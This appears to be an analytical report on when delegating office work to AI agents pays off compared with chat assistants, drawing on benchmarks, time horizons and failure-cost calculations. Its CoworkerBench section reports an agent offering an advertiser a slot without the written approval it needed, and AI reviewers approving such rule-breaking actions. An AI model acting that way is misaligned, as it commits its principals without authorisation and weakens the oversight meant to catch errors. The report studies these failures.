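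The study's estimate that Computer cuts the average task from 269 minutes to 36 relies on assumptions, and nobody timed the people. The 269 minutes comes from assumptions such as 15 minutes to write a file that the agent wrote, and the 36 includes an assumed 10 minutes of oversight. If the estimate is right, the time saved would outweigh almost any difference in success rate.

### When companies switch programmers to agents

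A University of Chicago study found that companies that made the agent the default in Cursor, a code editor, merged 39% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program. According to LeadDev, a news site for engineering managers, the study covered tens of thousands of developers and found that they did not have to reverse or fix changes more often.

That is good evidence that the finished work didn't get worse, but it doesn't measure the agent's success rate, because failed attempts that developers throw away never become merged changes. Such attempts may be common. In the real coding sessions collected for *SWE-chat* (2026), users committed only about 60% of the code that agents wrote.

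Counting output can also exaggerate the benefit of agents. *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* summarises research on more than 100,000 GitHub developers. Interactive coding agents raised coding activity by 140% and autonomous ones by 180%, but software releases rose by only 30%.

### What a million conversations can show

Anthropic (2026) compared success rates on a much larger scale in *Economic primitives*, its January report on how people use its Claude models. It sampled a million conversations from its chat product, Claude.ai, and a million records from its API, which other companies' software uses to send requests to Claude. Both samples came from one week in November 2025. Anthropic used Claude to assess the transcripts, and it rated 67% of the conversations and 49% of the API records as successful.

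If API use is taken to represent agents, their success rate would be 18 percentage points lower than that of people using chat. The gap appears to grow with the length of the task, measured by how long a person would need without AI. API success fell from about 60% on tasks of under an hour to about 45% on those of five hours or more, and the fitted line crossed 50% at 3.5 hours. Extending the line for Claude.ai suggests that its success rate would fall to 50% at about 19 hours. Anthropic suggests that people in a conversation break long tasks into steps and correct mistakes along the way.

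The API's tasks differed from Claude.ai's. Work made up 74% of API use but 46% of Claude.ai conversations. The API also had more coding and office administration, and much less teaching and creative writing. Task length can't explain the API's lower success rate, because its tasks were shorter on average (1.7 hours, compared with 3.1 for Claude.ai).

A bigger problem is that an API record is a single request and reply, sometimes from the middle of a longer job. An agent resolving an invoice dispute might send one request to choose which document to open, another to compare prices and a third to write an email. Claude would judge each request without seeing whether the customer got the right credit, so it could mistake a good intermediate step for an unfinished task. Anthropic (2026) confirms in its March report, *Learning curves*, that its coding agent, Claude Code, splits work into small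 API calls that the analysis labels as separate tasks. Other API records don't involve an agent, such as those from a program that sorts emails into categories.

The judgments of success are approximate for both agents and chat assistants. Anthropic checked them against a human researcher's ratings on a small set of conversations and describes its measures as directionally accurate, not exact. A transcript also ends before the person acts on the advice, and some of the failures in Bean and colleagues' medical experiment arose at that later stage.

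Whole sessions with an agent are a better guide than API records, but the success rate depends heavily on what counts as success. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. It counts success as "verified" only if there is evidence such as passing tests or saved work. Users with at least intermediate knowledge of the task reached verified success in 28–33% of sessions and at least partly succeeded in 91–92%. Novices reached verified success in 15% and at least partly succeeded in 77%.

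Claude Code succeeds roughly 30% of the time on the strict measure and roughly 90% on the loose one, compared with 67% for Claude.ai. The strict measure misses good work that leaves no evidence in the transcript, while the loose one includes jobs that somebody still had to finish.

The products also attract different users and run different models, so a raw comparison of their success rates partly reflects those differences. *Learning curves* found that people who had used Claude for at least six months had success rates about five percentage points higher than newer users, or three to four points after adjusting for differences such as the task. In its June report, Anthropic (2026) found that 54% of Claude Code sessions ran on Opus, its more capable class of model, compared with 10% of sessions in chat and Cowork combined. Cowork is a product for longer tasks.

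### How the choice of tasks distorts the comparison

Even perfect records of success would be misleading if people gave different tasks to chat assistants and agents. Suppose half the invoice office's disputes are easy and half are hard, with these invented success rates:

| | Easy disputes | Hard disputes | All disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat assistant | 95% | 85% | 90% |
| Agent | 90% | 70% | 80% |

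The agent is worse on both kinds of dispute, and ten points worse overall. Suppose the accountant is cautious, so nine in ten of the disputes given to the agent are easy, compared with two in ten of those handled with the chat assistant. The success rate would then be 88% with the agent and 87% with the chat assistant. A manager reading the office's records might conclude that the agent is worth using even if it saves no money. But if a failure costs $100, the agent needs to save $10 per dispute to make up for its additional failures.

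The comparison can also overstate the gap. Agents take effort to instruct and check, so people may save them for long jobs and use chat for quick questions. If nine in ten of the agent's disputes were hard and eight in ten of the chat assistant's were easy, the agent would succeed 72% of the time and the chat assistant 93%. That 21-point gap would be more than twice the true one.

Task selection probably affects Anthropic's data in two ways. According to its January report, API customers choose tasks that suit automation, while Claude.ai users choose tasks that benefit from back-and-forth. If people also avoid tasks they expect the AI to fail at, both success rates will be higher than they would be across all of an office's work.

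People also choose different tasks as models improve. *Better AI models enable more ambitious work* (Melas-Kyriazi) describes research by Cursor and the University of Chicago on developers at 500 companies between July 2025 and March 2026, which found that better models increased demand for AI. If developers give a better agent harder work, its recorded success rate could stay the same or even fall.

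### One request or a conversation

Benchmarks avoid this problem because the researchers choose the tasks. Most of the following tests measure whether an AI system does better with one request or with a conversation, which is one of the main differences between using an agent and using a chat assistant. None of them includes a person doing the steps with a chat assistant, so they can't measure R_chat directly.

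Two tests from 2025 gave opposite results on whether AI systems complete more tasks when they talk to a simulated user. In *CRMArena-Pro*, leading agents completed about 58% of customer-management tasks from a single request but about 35% when they had to talk to a simulated user. In *SWEET-RL*, GPT-4o succeeded on 16.2% of tasks from a single request and 40.4% when it could talk to a simulated user first.

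The results probably differ because the first requests contained different amounts of information. A conversation helps if it supplies missing information, as in *SWEET-RL*. If the first request is already complete, spreading the same information over several messages gives the agent more chances to miss something. An invoice agent that receives the full complaint, the invoice and the contract can handle the complaint much better than one that receives only "sort out this customer's bill".

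*UserSWE* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models on 72 software-repair tasks. Another AI system played the user, imitating how developers wrote in 20,859 real sessions. Those developers often opened with a vague message and sometimes blamed the wrong thing. The table shows the share of tasks that the four leading agents had resolved after one message and after up to eight. It also shows how often they succeeded on 42 other tasks in the usual single-request format.

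| Agent | After one message | After up to eight | Other tasks, single request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 25.0% | 80.6% | 64.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 31.9% | 76.4% | 78.6% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18.1% | 80.6% | 59.5% |
| GPT-6-Astra | 12.5% | 81.9% | 61.9% |

The low one-message rates are partly a result of the design. In 22 of the 72 tasks, the user brings up a second problem only after the first, so an agent could hardly finish those tasks after one message. The conversations are also easier than real ones, in which a user would have to notice that something was still broken. Wu and colleagues ran software tests after every turn and used the results to decide what the simulated user would say next.

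Even so, the test shows how much a delegated task can depend on what the person does after the first message. Fable 5.1 gained 44.5 points from the later messages. If a failed repair costs $100 and the user's time is worth $1 a minute, those messages are worth sending as long as they take less than about 45 minutes per task on average ($44.50). Fable 5.1 used about three turns per task, so the messages would normally take much less time than that.

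*EverydayBench* (2026) tested whether being able to operate websites helps a model complete everyday digital tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted 25 tasks, once with web search only and once with the ability to click, sort and fill in forms on websites. It passed eight tasks (32%) both times. Operating websites may matter more for jobs like issuing a credit memo, which require taking an action as well as finding an answer.

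### How much the agent would have to save

The table applies the formula to each measured gap. For tests that compared a single request with a conversation, the conversation stands in for the chat assistant and the single request for the agent. A negative saving means the agent could cost that much more and still break even.

| Comparison | Chat or conversation | Agent or single request | Gap in points | Saving needed at $10 per failure | At $100 | At $1,000 |
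|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, same students | 25% | 60% | −35 | −$3.50 | −$35 | −$350 |
| Perplexity, no dissatisfaction | 83.4% | 89.2% | −5.8 | −$0.58 | −$5.80 | −$58 |
| Perplexity, no medium or high dissatisfaction | 97.1% | 98.7% | −1.6 | −$0.16 | −$1.60 | −$16 |
| Claude.ai and API | 67% | 49% | +18 | $1.80 | $18 | $180 |
| Claude.ai and Claude Code, verified success | 67% | 30% | +37 | $3.70 | $37 | $370 |
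| Claude.ai and Claude Code, at least partial success | 67% | 90% | −23 | −$2.30 | −$23 | −$230 |
| *CRMArena-Pro* | 35% | 58% | −23 | −$2.30 | −$23 | −$230 |
| *SWEET-RL*, GPT-4o | 40.4% | 16.2% | +24.2 | $2.42 | $24.20 | $242 |
| Wu and colleagues, Fable 5.1 | 76.4% | 31.9% | +44.5 | $4.45 | $44.50 | $445 |
| *EverydayBench* | 32% | 32% | 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Only the first row comes from a study that had the same people do the same type of work with both tools and checked whether the results were right. That study favours the agent, but it had only 20 students and used models from early 2025. The rows measure different things, so averaging them would be meaningless.

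The invoice agent saves $8.50 per dispute in time and friction. If a failure costs $10, the saving covers every gap in the table, so the office can use the agent without knowing which row is closest to its own work. If a failure costs $100, the saving covers a gap of up to 8.5 points. Every positive gap in the table is larger than that, so the decision depends on whether the agent is less reliable on the office's own disputes.

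The office could find out by randomly assigning disputes to the agent or the chat assistant, which removes the selection problem. If the true success rates were 90% and 80%, it would need about 200 disputes for each method to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If each failure costs $1,000, the $8.50 saving offsets a difference in success rates of less than one percentage point. Detecting a one-point difference would take about 15,000 disputes for each method.

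## How often do agents finish multi-step work?

An agent that resolves an invoice dispute has to get a series of steps right, from finding the correct contract to writing to the correct customer. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and any mistake ruins the task, a 50-step task succeeds about 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). The invoice office needs 81.5%, which would require each step to succeed 99.6% of the time.

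Multiplying the success rates of each step gives too pessimistic an estimate if the agent can notice and repair its own mistakes. An agent that fixes four out of five of them lowers its failure rate from 1% to 0.2% per step, and finishes all 50 steps correctly about 90% of the time. But it can't repair a mistake that has already reached somebody else. If it can fix its mistakes in every step except the five that send something to a customer, only those five can make the task fail, and the task succeeds 95% of the time.

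Multiplying the success rates of the steps also gives the wrong rate for the whole task when mistakes share a cause. Suppose one dispute in a hundred is handwritten, and an agent that can't read handwriting gets every step of those disputes wrong but makes no other mistakes. Each step succeeds 99% of the time, and so does the whole task, however many steps it has.

### Success that halves with each horizon

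The steps in office work are hard to count, so researchers usually measure a task by how long it takes a person. METR describes agents by their time horizon, the length of task an agent is expected to complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR estimates the horizon by running an agent six times on each of a large set of software tasks and fitting a curve of success against human time. The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are rather than how long the agent works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

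The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple rule for turning a 50% horizon into other success rates, in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). He assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured in human time. Success then decays like a radioactive material. If h is the 50% horizon and t is the length of the task:

R = 2^(−t/h)

A task of one horizon succeeds half the time, a task of two horizons a quarter of the time, and a task of three horizons an eighth of the time. Setting R to the reliability threshold and solving for t gives the longest task worth handing to the agent:

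longest task = h × log₂(1/R*)

For the invoice office, R* is 0.815 and log₂(1/0.815) is 0.295, so the limit is about 0.3 of the 50% horizon.

| Success rate needed | Longest task, as a share of the 50% horizon | With a 10-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 10 hours |
| 80% | 0.32 | 3.2 hours |
| 81.5% | 0.30 | 3.0 hours |
| 90% | 0.15 | 1.5 hours |
| 99% | 0.0145 | 9 minutes |
| 99.9% | 0.0014 | 52 seconds |

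The last row is relevant to the argument that agents need 99.9% reliability before they can work alone. By Ord's rule, an agent that completes half of its ten-hour tasks would be that reliable only on tasks that take less than a minute.

The table uses a fixed threshold, R*, but R* can change with task length. Using an agent usually saves more time on longer tasks. If it saved $85 in handling a long dispute instead of $8.50, and a failure still cost $100, R* would fall from 81.5% to 5%. More often, though, a failed long task also costs more to put right. If the saving and the failure cost both grew tenfold, R* would stay at 81.5%.

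### How well the rule fits METR's data

Ord's rule predicts that an agent's 50% horizon is about three times its 80% horizon. In METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the 50% horizons were four to six times the 80% horizons.

Later agents fit the rule no better. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes METR's results for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%, while the rule predicts 44 minutes at 80%. By early 2026, METR had measured a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The rule predicts an 80% horizon of nearly four hours from that, but the best measured was about 1 hour 10 minutes. The 12-hour figure is very uncertain, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. But even 5.3 hours is four and a half times the 80% horizon,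 compared with the factor of about three that the rule predicts.

Agents therefore fail on short tasks more often than the rule predicts, probably because tasks of the same length differ a lot in difficulty. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If GPT-5 had had a 50% chance of succeeding on every task, all six runs would have given the same result on only about 3% of them.

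Such a mixture can produce METR's ratios even if Ord is right about each type of task. Suppose an agent has an 8-hour horizon on half of an office's tasks and a 15-minute horizon on the other half, and follows Ord's rule on both. Across all the tasks, its 50% horizon is about 55 minutes and its 80% horizon is 10.5 minutes, a ratio of just over five. If the office could separate the two types, then at the invoice threshold it would give the agent tasks of up to 2 hours 20 minutes from the first half and about 4 minutes from the second.

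Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty for AI systems. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. On Ord's rule, an agent with a one-hour horizon should succeed on 98% of 2-minute tasks and 71% of 30-minute ones. Fithian's curve suggests a much smaller drop over that range, then a steeper one for longer tasks. Raising an agent's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

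The length of task the invoice office can delegate depends on the choice of curve. METR's method uses a logistic curve, which falls more gradually than Ord's. A logistic curve drawn through GPT-5's two horizons gives 22 minutes as the longest task it would finish 81.5% of the time, while Ord's rule gives 40 minutes. An office that has only a published 50% horizon should probably multiply it by something closer to 0.15 than 0.3 to estimate this limit.

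### Why there are no 99% horizons

The two curves disagree more at high success rates. For GPT-5, Ord's rule gives a 99% horizon of about two minutes, and the logistic curve gives about 30 seconds. Both figures are calculated from the curves, not measured by testing GPT-5 on enough very short tasks to establish a 1% failure rate.

METR doesn't report 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, and they would have to be very short, which makes them hard to design and makes human times hard to measure reliably. The results would also depend heavily on choices of method and on faulty tasks. If 2% of the tasks were impossible because of a mistake in the files, a perfect agent would score 98% and have no 99% horizon. METR expects horizons at high reliability to have grown at a similar rate to the 50% and 80% ones, but an office can't work out the current 99% horizon from that rate alone.

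### METR's results in late 2026

METR's tasks became too easy for the best agents during 2026. In January, METR (2026) enlarged the set from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. By May, it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Cotra reports that, of 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time but only four reliably.

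*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports results on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Public models reached 50% horizons of up to 27 hours, meaning that the agent fails on half the tasks of that length, and horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Twenty-seven hours is between three and four eight-hour days, although *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) describes it as roughly a working week.

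A 27-hour horizon falls to about 8 hours at the invoice office's threshold under Ord's rule. It falls to 4.4 hours if success declines with task length as it did for GPT-5, and to 2.2 hours if the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is as wide as it was in early 2026. All three are far longer than an invoice dispute takes, but METR's tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and an agent may do much worse at accounts.

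The trend is more certain than the horizons. METR bases each horizon on how long people took to do the tasks, and ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the results while allowing for errors in those times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. If the human times were consistently wrong by as much as individual people differ from each other, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Most of the human times for the newest tasks are estimates, according to Faisal, so an error that large is possible. The 27-hour horizon could then be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

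At the current pace, a factor of 2.3 takes about four months. If the trend continues, agents that now complete a task half the time would complete it 81.5% of the time in about six months on Ord's rule, or nine to ten months on GPT-5's flatter curve. An office that has just rejected an agent as slightly too unreliable should expect to repeat the calculation within the year.

Progress is harder to measure on work that calls for judgement. METR asked models to design tests of AI systems for its own researchers to use, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on the design task, Faisal reports, whereas every model a year earlier was clearly below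 it. There are too few of these tasks to fit a trend yet.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most office work, with complete instructions and a clear definition of success. The people METR timed were skilled but new to the project, and someone who already knew the software or the customer would usually be quicker. An agent with a two-hour horizon is therefore closer to replacing two hours of a new contractor's time than two hours of an experienced colleague's. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests.

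### Real research tasks at AI companies

AI companies have started to publish how well agents do work their own staff need done. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers agents that help with its AI research. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that these agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help.

The agents' success rate averaged 46% but varied widely between kinds of work. They succeeded on 79% of checks that a model's training was going as planned, but on only 25% of complex programming tasks for inference, the software that runs a trained model. If OpenAI required a 60% success rate before handing work to agents, it would give them the checks and keep the inference work for people. If it used only the average, it would keep both for people.

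*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses the companies' figures to estimate 80% horizons for their internal work. The horizons are about 9 minutes at Google and 12 at OpenAI (16 with an adjustment). Estimates for the same models based on METR's benchmark are 41 times as long for Google, or about six hours, and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

Naam concludes that the well-known charts badly overstate what agents can do in real work. They probably do overstate it, since OpenAI also found that its models do less well on its employees' tasks than on METR's. The size of the gap is less certain, because METR didn't measure these models' 80% horizons for the comparison and Naam relied on extrapolations from a general index of AI capability.

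An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to tasks that no agent could complete, an objection Naam discusses. If 15% of the requests in a company's records were impossible because a file was missing or the idea behind an experiment was wrong, the agent would have to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. On Ord's rule, this alone would cut its 80% horizon by almost three-quarters. A person with a chat assistant would fail on the impossible requests too, so these failures lower both R_chat and R_agent and shouldn't count against the agent in the comparison.

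### A working day among colleagues

Many jobs are difficult because of the other people involved. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 100 simulated working days in 60 occupations. The agent has an inbox, a chat account, a calendar and a folder of background material. AI systems play its colleagues, who have their own goals and authority. The tasks themselves are easy, such as updating a schedule or writing an email, but the agent has to know what it may decide, promise or share. It passes a day only if it passes every check, and each day has between five and six checks on average.

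In one task, a network broadcast displaces a local television show, and the agent has to rearrange the schedule. An advertiser loses its slot as a result, and the agent may not offer a replacement until the sales manager has agreed in writing. The best agent, GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest reasoning setting, rebuilt the schedule and told everyone about it. On two of its three attempts, it also offered the advertiser a slot without approval. In one of those, it later tried to withdraw the offer, but the advertiser had already received it.

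Astra passed 68.2% of days on a single attempt. On the 94 tasks with three graded attempts, it passed 84.0% at least once and 50.0% every time. If each attempt had had an independent 68.2% chance of passing, it would have passed about 97% at least once and 32% every time. Its failures were therefore concentrated in certain tasks. Still, it passed some attempts and failed others on 34% of the 94 tasks, so one success would have been a poor guide to whether it would pass the same task again.

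| What the check asks | Passed by the average agent | Passed by the three strongest |
|---|---|---|
| Technical work the agent can do alone | 92.8% | 96.1% |
| Organisational work, apart from discretion | 76.3% | 89.2% |
| Discretion and fairness to colleagues | 61.3% | 74.1% |

The average agent passed 69.7% of the checks in the two organisational rows combined. Agents with high pass rates on single checks still fail many days. If checks failed independently, an agent with the pass rates in the last column would complete an average day about 55% of the time. Of the days with both technical and organisational checks that the strongest agents failed, they had passed all the technical checks on 79%.

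Setting a model to reason for longer cut its failures to do something required by 30%, but cut its failures to hold back from something it shouldn't do by only 10%. A general index of AI capability closely tracked how models did on most of the checks, but was a poor guide to how well they kept confidences. This finding is tentative because only 36 checks tested it, and human reviewers and the AI grader agreed least on those checks. If it holds, an office that handles private information can't assume that a newer model with better benchmark scores will be better at keeping that information confidential.

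Professionals also found these days difficult. Barres and colleagues had 54 professionals take the agent's place. Those working alone met 39.6% of the checks, and met every check on 6.2% of the days. An AI assistant raised the share of checks they met by about 20 percentage points. On 27 tasks where people and agents faced the same checks, the average agent scored 26 points higher than people on technical work and 21 points higher on organisational work, excluding discretion. It scored one point higher on discretion, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

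The comparison is unfair to the professionals, who were new to the company and worked against a clock that ran eight times faster than real time. An agent's turn took the same simulated time however much it read. Barres and colleagues therefore call the human scores a floor. The study still shows that an agent's failures on such work don't prove that a person with an assistant would have done better. An office's own staff, who know the sales manager and what needs approval, might do much better than these participants.

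The 68.2% probably understates how often Astra would succeed on ordinary days, because Barres and colleagues started with 3,354 generated tasks and kept only those that at least one of four models had failed. The figure could also be too high, because the AI grader was lenient when it made mistakes and simulated colleagues may be more patient than real ones. The commercial agent Devin, running Opus 5.5, passed 35.0% of the same days, so the software around a model can matter as well as the model.

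An AI reviewer may miss these failures. Barres and colleagues asked five models whether the agent had handled a day well, without showing them the checks. Four of the five rejected only 22–38% of the days on which the agent had failed. Often they noticed the action that broke the rules and approved of it. In the invoice office, a reviewer that cost almost nothing, caught 30% of wrong memos and never rejected a correct one would still be worth using, because it would cut the agent's cost from $23.50 to $18.82 per dispute. The agent would then be cheaper than the chat assistant, but 14% of disputes would still end with a wrong memo.

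### Knowing which tasks will fail

An unreliable agent is much less of a problem if it can predict when it is likely to fail. Besides calibration, the Princeton research on agent reliability measures discrimination, which is whether the agent is more confident on tasks it gets right than on those it gets wrong. An agent that states 80% confidence for every dispute and gets 80% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone identify which memos are wrong.

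In the invoice example, if the agent could identify every dispute it would get wrong and pass those to the accountant to handle with the chat assistant, the average cost would fall from $23.50 to $7.90. If it identified half of them and raised no false alarms, the cost would be $15.70. If it had perfect calibration but no discrimination, the cost would stay at $23.50.

Holistic Agent Leaderboard reports that calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, but discrimination has not improved consistently and has worsened on some benchmarks. Letting an agent decide which disputes need a person is therefore risky unless the office has compared the agent's stated confidence with its results.

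Consistency has improved little as well. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily, but overall reliability improved only slightly. It improved moderately on structured tasks and hardly at all on open-ended ones. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways of approaching a problem. Consistency has no value by itself, since an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent, but it makes failures easier to predict and avoid.

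Agents coped well with technical faults, but some models were much more sensitive than others to how an instruction was worded. An office that tests an agent with one carefully written prompt may overestimate how well the agent will do with the instructions its staff type. The amount of computing an agent used also varied from run to run, so a few expensive runs can raise its average cost per dispute.

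### Why the scores are so far apart

Published success rates for agents range from a few per cent to over 90%. *ClawBench* (2026) tests agents on 153 everyday tasks on 144 live websites, such as buying something, booking an appointment or applying for a job. It blocks the final submission so that no order or application goes through. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 33.3% of the tasks.

In *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues gave agents 240 real freelance projects, including architecture, video and game design. People judged whether a reasonable client would accept the work. The best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects when the benchmark appeared in October 2025. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the result is better evidence of how hard the projects are than of how well current agents perform.

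| Test | Work | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinniment and colleagues | Long tasks with checkable answers | Correct final result | 50% at up to 27 hours |
| Barres and colleagues | A simulated working day | Every check passed | 68.2% for the best agent |
| Udinmwen on OpenAI | Research tasks of two to four hours | Completed without human help | 46% |
| *ClawBench* | Everyday tasks on live websites | Correct final submission | 33.3% for Sonnet 4.6 |
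| *Remote Labor Index* | Freelance projects | A client would accept the work | 2.5% in October 2025 |

Task length explains part of the range. Half of the freelance projects took a person more than about 11.5 hours. At that length, Ord's rule gives a success rate of 3% with GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, close to the 2.5% that Manus achieved. The match may be a coincidence, because the flatter curve through GPT-5's two horizons gives about 21%. If that curve is more accurate, most of the difficulty came from the kind of work and the standard it had to meet.

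A stricter standard can lower a score even when the work is the same. In the television example, the agent had rebuilt the schedule correctly, so a test of the schedule alone would have passed all three attempts. The choice of tasks affects the score just as much. CoworkerBench left out tasks that none of its four screening models had failed, but real office work includes many such tasks.

An office should look for the test whose tasks and standard are most like its own, even if another test is better known and more recent. For invoice disputes, CoworkerBench is probably closer than METR's software tasks, because issuing a credit often depends on who has approved it.

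### What a finished task costs as tasks get longer

Failures make long tasks expensive even when each attempt is cheap. Suppose an agent's computing costs $5 for every hour that the task would take a person, and somebody repeats the task until it succeeds. On Ord's rule, the average number of attempts is 2^(t/h), so:

cost per success, per hour of human work = $5 × 2^(t/h)

The table compares this with a person who costs $60 an hour. The last column adds the cost of reviewing each attempt, which is $16.20 per hour of work if review takes 27% of the human time, as it did in GDPval.

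| Length of task | Success rate | Computing only | Computing and review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the 50% horizon | 71% | $7 | $30 |
| 1 horizon | 50% | $10 | $42 |
| 1.5 horizons | 35% | $14 | $60 |
| 2 horizons | 25% | $20 | $85 |
| 3 horizons | 12.5% | $40 | $170 |
| 4 horizons | 6.25% | $80 | $339 |

If computing is the only cost counted, the agent is cheaper than a person on tasks up to about 3.6 times as long as its horizon. Adding the cost of review lowers that limit to 1.5 times. Both limits are optimistic, because the agent can't do some tasks however often it tries.

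If an agent restarted as soon as it went wrong, the computing cost of a two-horizon task would fall from $20 to about $11 per hour of human work. The Princeton findings on discrimination suggest that agents can't yet be trusted to notice their mistakes and restart on their own.

Splitting the task is a more practical way to save money. If the office divides a two-horizon task into four parts and checks each before starting the next, each part is half a horizon long. The cost with review falls from $85 to $30 per hour of work, because a mistake in one part no longer spoils the other three. The saving depends on being able to tell whether each part is right, which is easier for a program with tests, or a credit calculation that the accountant can compare with the contract, than for a plan whose faults appear only at the end.

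## How does the spread of failure costs across tasks move the threshold?

The invoice office's 81.5% threshold uses an average failure cost of $100, but disputes vary. A wrong credit on a stationery order might take ten minutes to reverse, while one on a year's supply of steel could lose the customer. Alpay and Alpay allow for this with a task-level threshold, which replaces the average in their Proposition 1 with the failure cost of a single task, t:

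R*(t) = R_chat + K / C_f(t)

Failure costs have a heavy right tail if a small share of failures cost far more than the rest. The more tasks there are with very expensive failures, the more tasks an office should give to an agent that is slower than the chat assistant but more reliable. The reverse is true for an agent that is quicker and less reliable, like the one in the invoice example. The conclusion that heavy right tails favour agents therefore applies to the first kind of agent but not the second.

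### Why the rule reverses

For a single task, the comparison behind R* is:

(R_agent − R_chat) × C_f(t) ≥ K

If the agent is more reliable than the chat assistant, the bracket is positive. Dividing by it gives Alpay and Alpay's condition, C_f(t) ≥ K / (R_agent − R_chat), so the agent suits tasks above a certain failure cost. If the agent is less reliable, the bracket is negative, and dividing by a negative number turns the inequality round:

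C_f(t) ≤ |K| / (R_chat − R_agent)

For the invoices, this is 8.50/0.10, or $85. The office had already calculated this figure as a limit on the average failure cost, and it also works as a limit for each dispute.

| The agent, compared with the chat assistant | Tasks on which the agent is cheaper |
|---|---|
| Costs more to use, more reliable | Those with a failure cost above the break-even figure |
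| Costs less to use, less reliable | Those with a failure cost below the break-even figure |
| Costs less to use, at least as reliable | All |
| Costs more to use, no more reliable | None |

Alpay and Alpay's simulated agent belongs in the top row because it is 20 points more reliable than the chat assistant and costs 0.4 more to use. It breaks even at a failure cost of 0.4/0.2, or 2. No simulated task has a failure cost above 1.5, so the chat assistant is the better choice for every task. If 90% of tasks had a failure cost of 0.5 and the other 10% had one of 5.5, the average would still be 1, but the agent would save 0.7 on each task in the second group. A heavy tail therefore favours this agent, but an office that buys an agent to save time usually has one that is less reliable and costs less to use.

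### Unequal disputes with the same average

Suppose a mistake would cost $20 on 90% of the invoice office's disputes and $820 on the other 10%, so the average is still $100. On both kinds of dispute, the agent succeeds 80% of the time and the accountant with the chat assistant succeeds 90% of the time.

| | Cheap disputes | Costly disputes | All disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure cost | $20 | $820 | $100 |
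| Minimum success rate for the agent | 47.5% | 89.0% | 81.5% |
| Agent's saving in time and friction | $8.50 | $8.50 | $8.50 |
| Cost of the agent's extra failures | $2.00 | $82.00 | $10.00 |
| Net gain from using the agent | $6.50 | −$73.50 | −$1.50 |

Using the agent for everything loses $1.50 per dispute, as it did when every failure cost $100. Using it only for the cheap disputes saves $6.50 on each of nine disputes out of ten, an average of $5.85 across all disputes. This lowers the office's cost per dispute from $22.00 to $16.15 without any improvement in the agent.

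Prices for real work vary about this much. The 240 freelance projects in Mazeika and colleagues' *Remote Labor Index* cost $633 on average, but half cost $200 or less and some cost over $10,000. A client who has to commission the work again pays roughly the price a second time, although a project's price isn't the same as the cost of its failure.

A single average hides these differences. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studies the same problem in insurance. It notes that the same model can be harmless in a test environment and catastrophic in a regulated financial workflow. In the paper's simulated portfolio, charging every customer the same premium for the same product made low-risk customers overpay by $17,000 to $20,000 per insured episode, while some financial customers underpaid by up to $55,000. An office that applies a $100 failure cost to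 every dispute makes the same kind of error. It overstates the cost of most failures by $80 and understates the rest by $720.

### Fatter tails and wider spreads

If failures on the costly disputes became ten times as expensive and the others stayed the same, the average failure cost would rise from $100 to $838. The agent's overall minimum success rate would rise from 81.5% to 89.0%, and using it for every dispute would lose $75.30 per dispute. Using it only on cheap disputes would still gain $5.85.

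Failure costs can also spread out while their average stays the same. An office where every failure costs $100 has the same average as one with the $20 and $820 mix, and the overall minimum is 81.5% in both. The quick agent is not worth using on any $100 dispute, but it is worth using on the $20 disputes, which make up 90% of the mix.

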